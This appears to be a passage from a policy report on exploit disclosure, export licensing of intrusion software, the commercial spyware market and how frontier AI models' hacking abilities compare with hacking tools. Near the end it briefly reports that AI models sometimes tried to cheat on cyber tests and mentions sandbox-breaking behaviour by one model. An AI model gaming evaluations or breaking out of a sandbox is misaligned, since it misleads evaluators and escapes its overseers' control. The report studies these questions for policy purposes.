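*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared ways of announcing flaws, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 companies. Attacks started sooner and reached more of the companies when the finder of a flaw told everyone at once than when the finder told the maker first. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. On LSE's business blog, the two researchers suggested that telling everyone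 at once had also sped up defenders' countermeasures. The effect on attackers was greater in periods when many flaws were disclosed, which is worrying for 2026.

These comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of publishing an exploit from the effects of other information released around the same time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 zero-days in which the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Exploit code may have caused some of that rise, but the announcement and the patch may have contributed too. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006) found that flaws with patches drew more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without patches.

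The gap between these events is also shrinking. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, with a median delay of two days. The mean was 91 days because a few exploits came out much later. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the median on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025.

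Project Glasswing provides a more recent test because it suddenly increased the supply of published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the companies that had early access to Anthropic's model with 26 large companies outside China that did not. For the companies with early access, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. This is evidence that attacks don't rise in proportion to the number of public exploits. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, and attackers may not have wanted the extra flaws.

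A large publisher of exploits could produce better evidence by releasing a random half of its exploits alongside their patches and the other half a month later. The two groups would be equally attractive to attackers on average, so a difference in attacks could be attributed to the timing.

### When is publication worth the risk?

Tavis Ormandy, who is well known for finding software flaws, defended publication during the Exchange dispute. He admitted that tools can't be shared with professionals without also reaching attackers, but he thought the benefits were greater. One benefit, described in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), is that defenders can turn public exploit code into rules that search a network's logs for signs of an attack. For 33 of the 45 flaws in the study, an exploit was public a median of 22 days before anyone published such a rule.

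The case against publishing is that a ready-made exploit lets a gang attack thousands of machines without a specialist who could write one. The benefits of publishing go mostly to organisations with staff who can use the code, while a small clinic that patches slowly bears more of the risk.

This makes publication before a patch hard to justify when attacks have not yet begun. The Cyentia comparison may exaggerate the harm, but it showed no sign of the faster repairs that supporters expect. Once attacks have begun, defenders need a way to recognise them, and publishing the detection rule without the exploit, as Graeber suggests, would often provide one.

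The case for publishing an exploit is stronger after a patch is released, especially if owners need the exploit to check that the patch works. Tarn's student could publish a detection rule with the patch and hold the exploit back for a few weeks while the hospitals update. That delay now protects the hospitals from fewer people, because language models can help turn a patch into an exploit.

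## Do export licences work for intrusion software?

In most countries, the student who found the flaw in Tarn's gateway can lawfully own an exploit for it but may need an export licence, a government permit, to send it abroad. Governments require these licences for listed goods that are dual-use in the older sense of having both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and machine tools.

An exporter compares its product with the technical descriptions on its government's control list. If the product matches one, the exporter applies for a licence and tells officials what the product is, what it costs, who is buying it, who will use it and for what. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. An individual licence usually covers one deal, while a global licence can cover many. Emailing a file across a border counts as an export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology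 to a foreign national inside the country also counts, and is called a "deemed export".

### From a shared list to national law

Much of the dual-use list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, India, Russia and nearly all of the EU, but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty. Any member can propose an entry, but all of them must agree to it, and each then writes it into its own law. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) counts at least 22 other states, including Israel, that use this list or the EU's version of it.

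Each Wassenaar member decides its own licences, so two members can reach opposite decisions about the same product and buyer. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale to a non-member. Wassenaar guidelines recommend weighing human rights before exporting conventional weapons, but contain no such recommendation for dual-use goods.

### What the 2013 entries cover

Members added intrusion software in 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of abuses during the Arab Spring. They defined it as software designed or modified to avoid detection, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data or take control.

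The export control list covers systems and programs specially designed to create, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sells a spyware control server abroad is therefore exporting a listed item, but a traveller who crosses a border with an infected phone is not.

Security researchers also create and deliver intrusion software, and explain to one another how to develop it. Suppose the student lives in Ohio, Tarn's engineers work in Finland, and the exploit must bypass a protection that stops the gateway from running outside code. The student's email explaining how the exploit does this is technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to Finland is an export. Under the original wording, the student would have needed a licence to help Tarn fix its product.

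The controls are less clear about finished exploits. Read literally, they cover notes on how to build an exploit but might not cover the exploit itself, because it could count as intrusion software, which is not controlled. Bromley and Brockmann found that some governments nevertheless treat sales of exploits as covered, unless the sale is part of reporting a flaw.

### The American attempt

In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, proposed a rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada. It expressly covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on exploiting flaws. By default, officials would refuse items that contained or supported zero-day exploits, and they could also ask to see source code.

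The proposed US rules drew almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), critics thought that the entries covered far more than their drafters intended, that legitimate businesses would need too many licences, and that the technology entry could cripple research. Privacy International wanted spyware controlled, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) also found that the text lacked strong and clear protections for research.

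The US went back to Wassenaar to negotiate changes rather than write exemptions into American law alone, and in December 2017 the members published narrower entries. The technology entry no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and a note excludes ordinary software updates. The members also replaced a vague phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes an attacker's server more closely.

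The student can now write to Tarn without a licence. But the exemption covers only communication with people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, which excludes brokers. It also doesn't cover penetration-testing products. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) finds signs that some governments use the entries to license advanced testing tools and exploits.

### The exception, step by step

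In October 2021, eight years after agreeing to the entries, the United States adopted them along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters that meet its conditions can ship without applying for a licence. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* gives the text in force in August 2026, which the bureau had not amended since May 2022.

| Question | When the exception is unavailable |
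|---|---|
| What is the item? | It falls under stricter entries, such as those for some encryption products or covert listening devices |
| Where is it going? | A country under the tightest US controls, such as Iran or North Korea |
| Who will use it? | A government body in a long list of countries of concern, or a private user in a shorter list that includes China and Russia, with exceptions for both |
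| What does the exporter know? | It knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission |

An exporter that fails any step has to find another exception or apply for a licence. The steps don't apply if the item is already public, because these rules don't cover published software and technology. The student can therefore post an exploit publicly without a licence, but may need one to send it privately to a company in Shanghai.

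The third step has the most exceptions. An American company may send a testing tool to a hospital, bank or insurer in China, because the rule makes an exception for those users, but it would need a licence to sell the same tool to a Saudi ministry. A sale to French police passes the third step, since France is not on either list. If the product is spyware for suspects' phones, however, the sale fails the fourth step, because the company knows the phones' owners haven't agreed.

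Law firms found all this difficult. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021) calls the exception complex and limited in many important ways. The bureau expected only 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That sum covers filling in the forms, but not the legal fees for working out whether a company needs to apply, or any loss when a researcher holds back an email because of the rules.

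### Europe's clause for unlisted tools

The EU's dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. When the EU rewrote it in 2021, members of the European Parliament wanted it to cover surveillance tools that didn't match a Wassenaar description. Article 5 therefore lets an authority require a licence for an unlisted item if it is specially designed for covert surveillance of people and may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks show that an item is intended for such a use must tell the authority.

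By March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which either had happened. Some governments may have used the clause without disclosing it, but a simpler explanation is that the authority has to know about the sale of an unlisted item, and the seller, who is best placed to report it, would be reporting a likely abuse by a customer. Some states have gone further in national law. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Bulgaria requires a licence whenever Article 5's conditions are met.

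Britain has had more success by basing controls on who the buyer is. Since 2022 it has been able to require a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for the police, armed forces or security services of an embargoed country, and it added China to the countries covered. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used this power on several kinds of surveillance technology. Officials need only establish who the customer is, which is easier than proving what the customer will do with the goods.

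### What licensing has stopped

European governments do refuse licences. Bromley and Maletta collected the EU's figures, and the table adds up their categories for the years with data on both approvals and refusals.

| Year | Licences for intrusion-software systems | Licences for all listed surveillance tools | Refusals for all such tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 192 | 34 |
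| 2019 | 8 | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 115 | 35 |

In 2017, the only year with refusals broken down by type, governments refused 13 licences for intrusion-software systems and granted 16. They refused 20 licences for equipment that intercepts mobile phones and granted 168. Officials evidently treated intrusion software as the riskier product. Some companies may also have never applied because they expected a refusal.

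The figures don't show whether refused customers gave up or bought from someone else. Some of the 16 licences may have been for testing tools, and one licence can cover a single copy or a large contract. Only 14 of the EU's 27 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. At least 15 companies in the EU make tools for extracting data from seized phones and computers, yet governments reported just two licences or applications for these in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because many products don't meet the technical description. Britain and Switzerland publish more detail. A US law of August 2025 requires an annual report on licensing, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

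The case of Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, shows what the licence system can do when officials enforce it. The Italian government gave the company a global export licence in 2015. That July, a hacker published its internal emails, which revealed dealings with Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy revoked the licence in spring 2016, and the company then had to apply for approval of each sale outside the EU. But the government had approved the exports, and it acted only after the hack exposed the customers.

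The case of FinFisher, a Munich company, is better evidence for export licensing. In 2017 researchers found its spyware on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. The German government said it had granted no licences for intrusion software since the rule took effect in 2015, so a new version in Turkey was a reason to suspect an illegal export. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint, police searched the company's offices in 2020, and it filed for insolvency in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling to Turkish intelligence without a licence. Proving that the spyware had been misused against a particular person would have been much harder than proving an unlicensed sale.

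Companies can also move abroad. Israel cut the number of countries to which its firms could readily sell cyber tools from 102 to 37 in November 2021, the newspaper Calcalist reported. Some Israeli spyware firms later closed, and Israeli specialists set up new ones in Barcelona. Spain also applies the Wassenaar entries, so firms there need licences for the same tools, but from different officials. Licensing officials can be lenient. The Greek government admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar.

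Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, with 25 of them in India, Israel and Italy. All three countries apply the Wassenaar list. Most of the known trade is therefore already within reach of a licensing office, and the larger weakness is what governments choose to approve. (Washington has also blacklisted some spyware firms, which doesn't depend on the seller's government.)

### A list that has stopped growing

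The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) says members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but it mentions no change on intrusion software. Consensus has become difficult since Russia invaded Ukraine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* says a Russian veto blocked several additions in 2025.

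The EU can now add items to its control list despite a veto. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that member states accept commitments outside the consensus and the European Commission adds them to the EU list. The Commission did this in 2025 and in November 2026, chiefly for advanced chips and the machines that make them. The EU could add surveillance tools in the same way, but summaries of the two updates mention none. In the United States, the Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic in June 2026 by writing to the company, without changing the US control list.

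### The encryption precedent

Governments have tried to license software before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits without case-by-case approval. Netscape offered a version of its browser with weaker encryption outside the United States. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days using computers at his research institute.

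Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export controls. Supporters of the email program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government largely dropped the controls in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites use the weak encryption designed for export.

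The comparison holds for published exploits and knowledge because anyone can copy them, other countries produce them, and controls mostly burden people who apply for licences. The 2015 proposal repeated the earlier mistake by treating researchers' explanations as goods.

The comparison with encryption controls is much weaker for a complete spyware system. Every browser and bank was going to need encryption, so the controls threatened to harm millions of users, whereas spyware makers sell to a few dozen governments. Unlike exported encryption, which kept working, spyware stops working as phone makers patch the flaws it uses. The customer therefore depends on the seller for new exploits, and officials who regret a licence can cut off the supply.

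### What a licence can hold on to

A licence works best when officials can recognise the item from a description, count the transfers, and name the seller and the user. Spyware sold to a police force under contract meets all these conditions, so licensing can work if the state is willing to refuse a sale. A commercial testing tool is nearly as easy to track, but officials can't tell from the product what the buyer intends to do with it. A privately sold exploit can pass through two brokers before anyone uses it, and the final user may not appear on any form.

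Export licences are even harder to apply to services. If a customer hires hackers to break into a rival's email, the tools may never cross a border. Spyware companies can also keep the software on their own servers and let customers log in. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments disagree over whether this is an export and who the exporter would be. But the seller knows who its customers are and can count every login, so a state that treated access as an export would have better records to inspect than it gets when a file is sent abroad.

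## Who may sell spyware and hacking services, and who may buy them?

A government that wants spyware can usually buy it legally. No treaty bans the trade, and companies can sell to most of the world's police forces and intelligence agencies if they obtain any required export licence. Beyond licensing, the main restraints are blacklists, court orders and voluntary codes, nearly all of which date from 2021 or later.

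Diplomats use the term "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" for hacking tools and services sold on a market, including spyware. The trade association techUK (2025) lists among them vulnerability research, exploits and malware, as well as services in which a company does the hacking itself or sells access to a target's systems.

### Sellers and buyers

*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), published by the Atlantic Council, maps 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 are spyware vendors. The rest are subsidiaries, suppliers, partner firms, holding companies, investors and individuals. A 2025 update raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries and found more investors in the United States than in any other country. The count probably misses many brokers, because researchers can only map the companies they can trace.

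British intelligence believes that about 100 countries have bought such tools, as Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* The British estimate in 2023 was at least 80. Both figures count past buyers, so they don't show whether any country has stopped buying. ITPro's *UK leads international efforts to tackle 'hackers for hire'* cites a British estimate that the trade doubles every ten years, or grows about 7% a year. According to Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process can help combat commercial spyware abuse*, at least 19 of the 48 governments known to pursue dissidents abroad use commercial spyware.

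### How a sale works

Suppose a police force with no hackers of its own wants to read suspects' phones. It invites bids, and a local reseller bids on behalf of a foreign vendor. The vendor wrote the spyware and the control system, but may have bought the exploits from a broker, who bought them from someone like Tarn's student. If the vendor wins, it gets an export licence if its country requires one, installs the system and trains the officers.

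Spyware contracts usually limit how many phones the police can watch at once. An executive of NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, testified that its standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for 15 phones at a time. That is about $470,000 per slot, though the police can reuse a slot once they have finished with a target.

The vendor stays involved after the sale because police need new exploits as phone makers patch old flaws. It can therefore cut off an abusive customer by withholding updates. How much the vendor knows about its customers' targets is disputed. NSO long maintained that it did not operate Pegasus for its customers, but lawyers for the messaging service WhatsApp cited testimony that customers only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

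| Stage | Who decides | Where oversight could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Researchers, brokers, exploit developers | Rules on former officials' work, records of earlier buyers |
| Finance | Owners, investors, banks | Disclosure of owners, sanctions |
| Sale | Vendor, reseller | Export licence, customer checks, a ban on resale |
| Purchase | Ministry or police force | List of excluded vendors, budget approval |
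| Use | Investigators | Warrants, logs that an outsider can inspect |
| Support | Vendor | Suspension when evidence of abuse appears |

### What states have promised

UN member states have agreed by consensus on voluntary norms for their behaviour in cyberspace. Under two of these norms, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques and the use of harmful hidden functions, and should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. The norms date from a 2015 report by government experts, and the General Assembly has endorsed them.

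The norms are too general to settle many cases. A state that licenses spyware for a friendly police force can argue that the tool isn't malicious. The American equities process and China's 48-hour rule both involve reporting flaws to somebody, but the norm on reporting doesn't settle what a government may do with a flaw in the meantime.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London on 6 February 2024 to address the market for hacking tools. The founding declaration, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), calls for international action but also recognises a need for legitimate development and use of these tools. The process has therefore tried to regulate the market rather than ban it. It covers only commercial tools, so it doesn't apply to an exploit that the NSA writes for itself.

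States in the Pall Mall Process agreed on a code of practice in Paris in April 2025. It had 21 initial supporters, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*, and now has 27. The code, published by the UK government as *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), has four pillars. Accountability means acting within the law and penalising those who don't. Precision means limiting tools to necessary and lawful uses. Oversight requires independent review of what agencies do, and transparency requires governments and companies to know their suppliers.

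The commitments apply to states in three roles. As regulators, they should consider the risk of repression when they license exports, tie each licence to a specific user and purpose, and use measures such as prosecutions or travel bans against people who profit from abuse. They should also give victims a way to seek redress. As customers, states should check vendors' human rights records and decide which of their own agencies may buy. As users, they should record who authorised each use and let a court, legislature or other independent body review it.

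Some of the commitments address problems with state stockpiles. The code asks governments to set up a process for deciding what to do with the software flaws they discover, and to reduce the risk that officials misuse their hacking skills after leaving government. It also encourages companies to prevent leaks of their tools, which Trenchant failed to do with Peter Williams.

The code is non-binding, so a state can support it and still buy from any vendor. Its wording is also often weak. Of its 47 listed practices, 17 are only to explore opportunities to do something. One of these covers excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, which is probably the most useful thing a customer could do.

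### The code for companies

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed the code for industry, which was issued as guidelines. An earlier consultation drew 68 responses, 27 of them from companies. Forty-three countries attended the conference, according to Martin (2026) in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. A Greek report by Dnews, *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, names the 14, which include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Thirteen of the 25 states publicly listed as supporters of the code for states did not endorse the guidelines, including Greece, which has licensed exports of Predator spyware.

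Under the guidelines, vendors, resellers, suppliers and investors should check who a buyer is, who owns it and how it might misuse the product. Contracts should forbid resale without approval. Companies should investigate complaints, and should stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They need only "consider" a remedy for victims.

Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that the guidelines do not include the mandatory kill switches campaigners had asked for, which would let a vendor disable a system remotely. Governments, not companies, endorsed the guidelines, and companies that ignore them face no penalties. Any pressure on companies to follow them will have to come from the states that buy the tools and license their export.

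Israel and India have stayed out of the process, and so has Spain, despite its new spyware firms. Of the three main host countries in Bromley and Maletta's count, only Italy takes part. The most troubling companies have not taken part either. The Record noted in 2025 that the participants included NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales, which don't sell the services that repressive governments use against exiles.

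### What Washington has kept and what it has relaxed

The United States can put more pressure on the trade than anyone else, because vendors want its customers, technology and investors. It introduced four measures between 2021 and 2024.

| Measure | What it does | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (Entity List) | Americans need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed firm. NSO and its Israeli competitor Candiru joined the list in 2021 | Candiru was still listed in October 2026 |
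| Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Federal agencies may not use commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments | Immigration officials restarted a spyware contract in August 2025 that they had paused for review under the order |
| Visa bans (2024) | The State Department can refuse visas to people involved in misusing spyware, and to their close relatives | It seldom names anyone, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it still does this |
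| Financial sanctions (2024) | The Treasury freezes assets and bars Americans from doing business with the target | The Treasury removed three people linked to Predator's maker, Intellexa, in December 2025, then sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero in February 2026 |

The immigration contract was with Paragon, a company founded in Israel that presented itself as a responsible alternative to NSO. A US private equity firm bought Paragon in late 2024. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. The 2023 order does not prohibit every commercial tool, so the contract doesn't prove that the agency violated the order. But officials decide what counts as a significant risk case by case, mostly in private.

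The blacklist restricts what Americans can send to a listed company, but it doesn't stop them from buying the company. American investors acquired NSO in October 2025, and ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* says Candiru reportedly has an American owner too, Integrity Labs. American ownership could make a vendor easier for US courts to reach, but it also gives the vendor shareholders who can lobby in Washington to get it off the list.

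The US government is also widening the private sector's role in hacking. *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted US companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. These companies will need exploits, so the memorandum could increase demand for exploits sold by brokers, even if every operation is lawful. The administration still endorsed the Pall Mall guidelines three months later. It seems to want a market that serves the United States and its friends, rather than a smaller one.

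### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after NSO's customers used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 users with Pegasus spyware. In December 2024 Phyllis Hamilton, a judge in California, found NSO liable under US and Californian hacking laws and for breach of contract. She also penalised the company for refusing to hand over evidence, according to *NSO Group liable under CFAA for hacking WhatsApp servers* by EPIC, an American privacy group.

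In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its costs and $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October, the judge ruled the punitive damages excessive and cut them to about $4 million, nine times the award for costs (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO owes about $4.4 million in all, less than it used to charge one European government for a standard package.

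The accompanying court order matters more than the money. It permanently bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, and NSO had told the judge that such an order could put it out of business (Smalley, 2025, *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case*). NSO appealed, and in May 2026, while the case was before the Ninth Circuit appeals court, the press freedom group CPJ and ten other groups filed a brief supporting the order (CPJ, 2026).

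Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, told the court that NSO had begun violating the order "almost immediately", according to The Wire's *Meta says NSO continued Pegasus operations despite WhatsApp injunction* (2026). On 16 October the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt. She found that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. The order's wording also hurt WhatsApp's case because it barred NSO from creating new accounts but did not clearly ban the use of accounts it already had, Dreid (2026) explains in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*.

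WhatsApp presumably held back detail because describing how it detects spyware would help NSO avoid detection. Any technology company that sues a spyware vendor faces this problem, and few can afford six years of litigation. The ruling still leaves the ban in place, and a future motion with fuller evidence could succeed.

### Has the pressure reduced abuse?

Some spyware companies have closed after being exposed. The Israeli vendor QuaDream reportedly shut down in 2023, soon after researchers described its spyware, and FinFisher went bankrupt during a criminal investigation. Others have carried on under new names. Hacking Team, a Milan company that lost its export licence, became Memento Labs under a new owner. In 2025, Kaspersky found Memento's spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus. Candiru has changed its registered name several times.

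Candiru is also the clearest case of a blacklisted firm whose product stayed in use. The National's *Israeli company used online ads to run spy operation* (2026) says Candiru's spyware compromised 45 computers at the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025, at least two years after the United States blacklisted it. In October 2026 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab and the security company Confiant reported that Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising agency, had helped spyware companies find targets and infect their devices through online advertisements.

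Google and the trade body IAB Europe had both listed Discover-Tech as an approved advertising vendor. Google has since removed it from its platforms and IAB Europe has suspended it, but only after outsiders had investigated. Those decisions cut off a supplier Candiru was relying on, and may have hurt it more in a week than the trade blacklist did in some years.

Prices are harder to interpret. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for a set of iPhone exploits in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million in 2024. Part of the increase must come from better phone security, which makes working exploits scarcer. But the increase also means buyers were still willing to pay, and offers would be unlikely to rise this much in a shrinking market. These are advertised prices, and the exploits may have sold for less.

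Nobody has a reliable count of victims from before and after these measures, so it's impossible to say how much abuse they prevented. The available signs are discouraging. For example, commercial vendors led state espionage groups in Google's 2025 count of zero-days. *Cyber mercenaries*, a statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, concludes that efforts so far have not slowed the threat.

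### Do voluntary codes change anything?

Critics of the Pall Mall Process argue that its codes bind only those who agree to them. Even if all 27 supporters are buyers, about 73 of the estimated 100 countries that buy hacking tools have made no commitment. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a German foreign-policy institute, told Panagiotopoulos that the code is only a declaration of intent unless there is a way to hold states to account. She also thinks many governments are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism, because they consider these tools important to their security.

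A more basic criticism is that a code of responsible use makes the trade respectable. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argues that the process has moved governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Some participants also complain that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own industries. The organisers answer the first criticism by saying they won't consult companies under sanctions, which excludes the best-known offenders but not those that haven't been caught.

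Supporters reply that a few large customers can change how vendors behave. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues for starting with the governments that buy spyware. A vendor that wants American, German and Japanese contracts has a reason to turn down a customer whose abuses would make it lose all three. Paragon stopped supplying Italy in 2025 after the WhatsApp disclosures, though Italian officials described the decision as mutual.

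The incentive may divide the market. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that some companies will serve governments that support the code, while others will serve the governments most likely to abuse the tools. People in the supporting countries would be safer from their own police, but exiles from the other countries would be no better off. Lawfare published a related warning that government action might push sellers underground instead of changing their conduct.

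Purchasing rules seem the most promising part of the codes, because a government can apply them without Israel's or India's agreement. They work only if the buyer is willing to refuse a product it wants, and the American contract with Paragon is not an encouraging start. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Starks that states are acting at home but have no mechanism for reporting what they have done. Supporters of the codes could begin by publishing which vendors they have excluded and why, so that a police force elsewhere could check a bidder's record before signing a contract.

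## How does a general-purpose AI model differ from a hacking tool?

A spyware seller can tell a police force which phones its product works on, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't give a customer a comparable list. A hospital could use a model to draft letters, and Tarn's student could use the same model to find the missing check in the gateway and write both an exploit and a patch for it. Whether the rules for hacking tools suit such a model depends on how good it is at this work and how closely it resembles those tools.

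### What current models can do

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Claude Mythos Preview had already found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Researchers mostly test three abilities: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, and getting through a network one step at a time.

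The newest figures on finding flaws come from Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which uses 1,829 publicly known flaws. Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another Claude model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training, and the percentages don't count false alarms.

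The two results matter for the equities process because they show how much the models' findings overlap. Mythos 5.2 missed only 10.4% of the flaws, so even if Opus 5.5 found all of those, the two models must have found at least 70.9% of the flaws in common. If an agency had used Mythos 5.2 to find these flaws, anyone running Opus 5.5 on the same code would have found at least 79% of the flaws the agency found. The overlap may be smaller for unpublished flaws, since those are probably harder to find. But a security firm told Anthropic that other frontier models had missed only one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

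For exploits, the best outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The review combines about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

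In ExploitBench, one of the harder tests in the index, the model receives a description of a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It has to exploit the flaw with the usual protections switched on. The test covers 41 such flaws and gives partial credit for each of 16 capabilities the model gains. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, with the protections off. Neither test requires the model to find the flaw itself. Even a model with full marks on ExploitBench would have control only inside the browser's sandbox, a walled-off area that a real attacker would still have to escape. Only one of the fifteen or so tests, from Microsoft, explicitly measures defence.

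Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, so people may just have searched more. The security start-up AISLE said even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview more clearly improved on earlier models by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves people time. Later models may have widened the gap. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures on Firefox, although the two models may not have done the same amount of searching.

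Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out longer attacks. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete intrusion requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the intrusion in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which each test a single skill and which no model could solve before April 2025.

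Because the model made only ten attempts at the simulated network, its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but not that it could beat a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, in that evaluation. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing members completed it in three of ten attempts.

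More recent models do better on a similar test from the security company Irregular. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its attempts, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

All these results depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI has found that models score higher when testers raise the limit, so a test with a low limit understates what a patient attacker could do. Cheating can inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, so a pass doesn't always prove that the model has the skill being tested.

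### The comparison

The table compares an exploitation toolkit with a model that customers use through its developer's service, and with an open-weight model.

| Property | Exploitation toolkit | Model behind a service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixed by the exploits inside | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Can an expert list and classify the contents? | Largely, by reading the code | No, only test what the model does | No, even with the weights in hand |
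| Skill the user needs | Enough to choose a target and run it | Often less, but varies with the task | The same, plus the skill to set it up |
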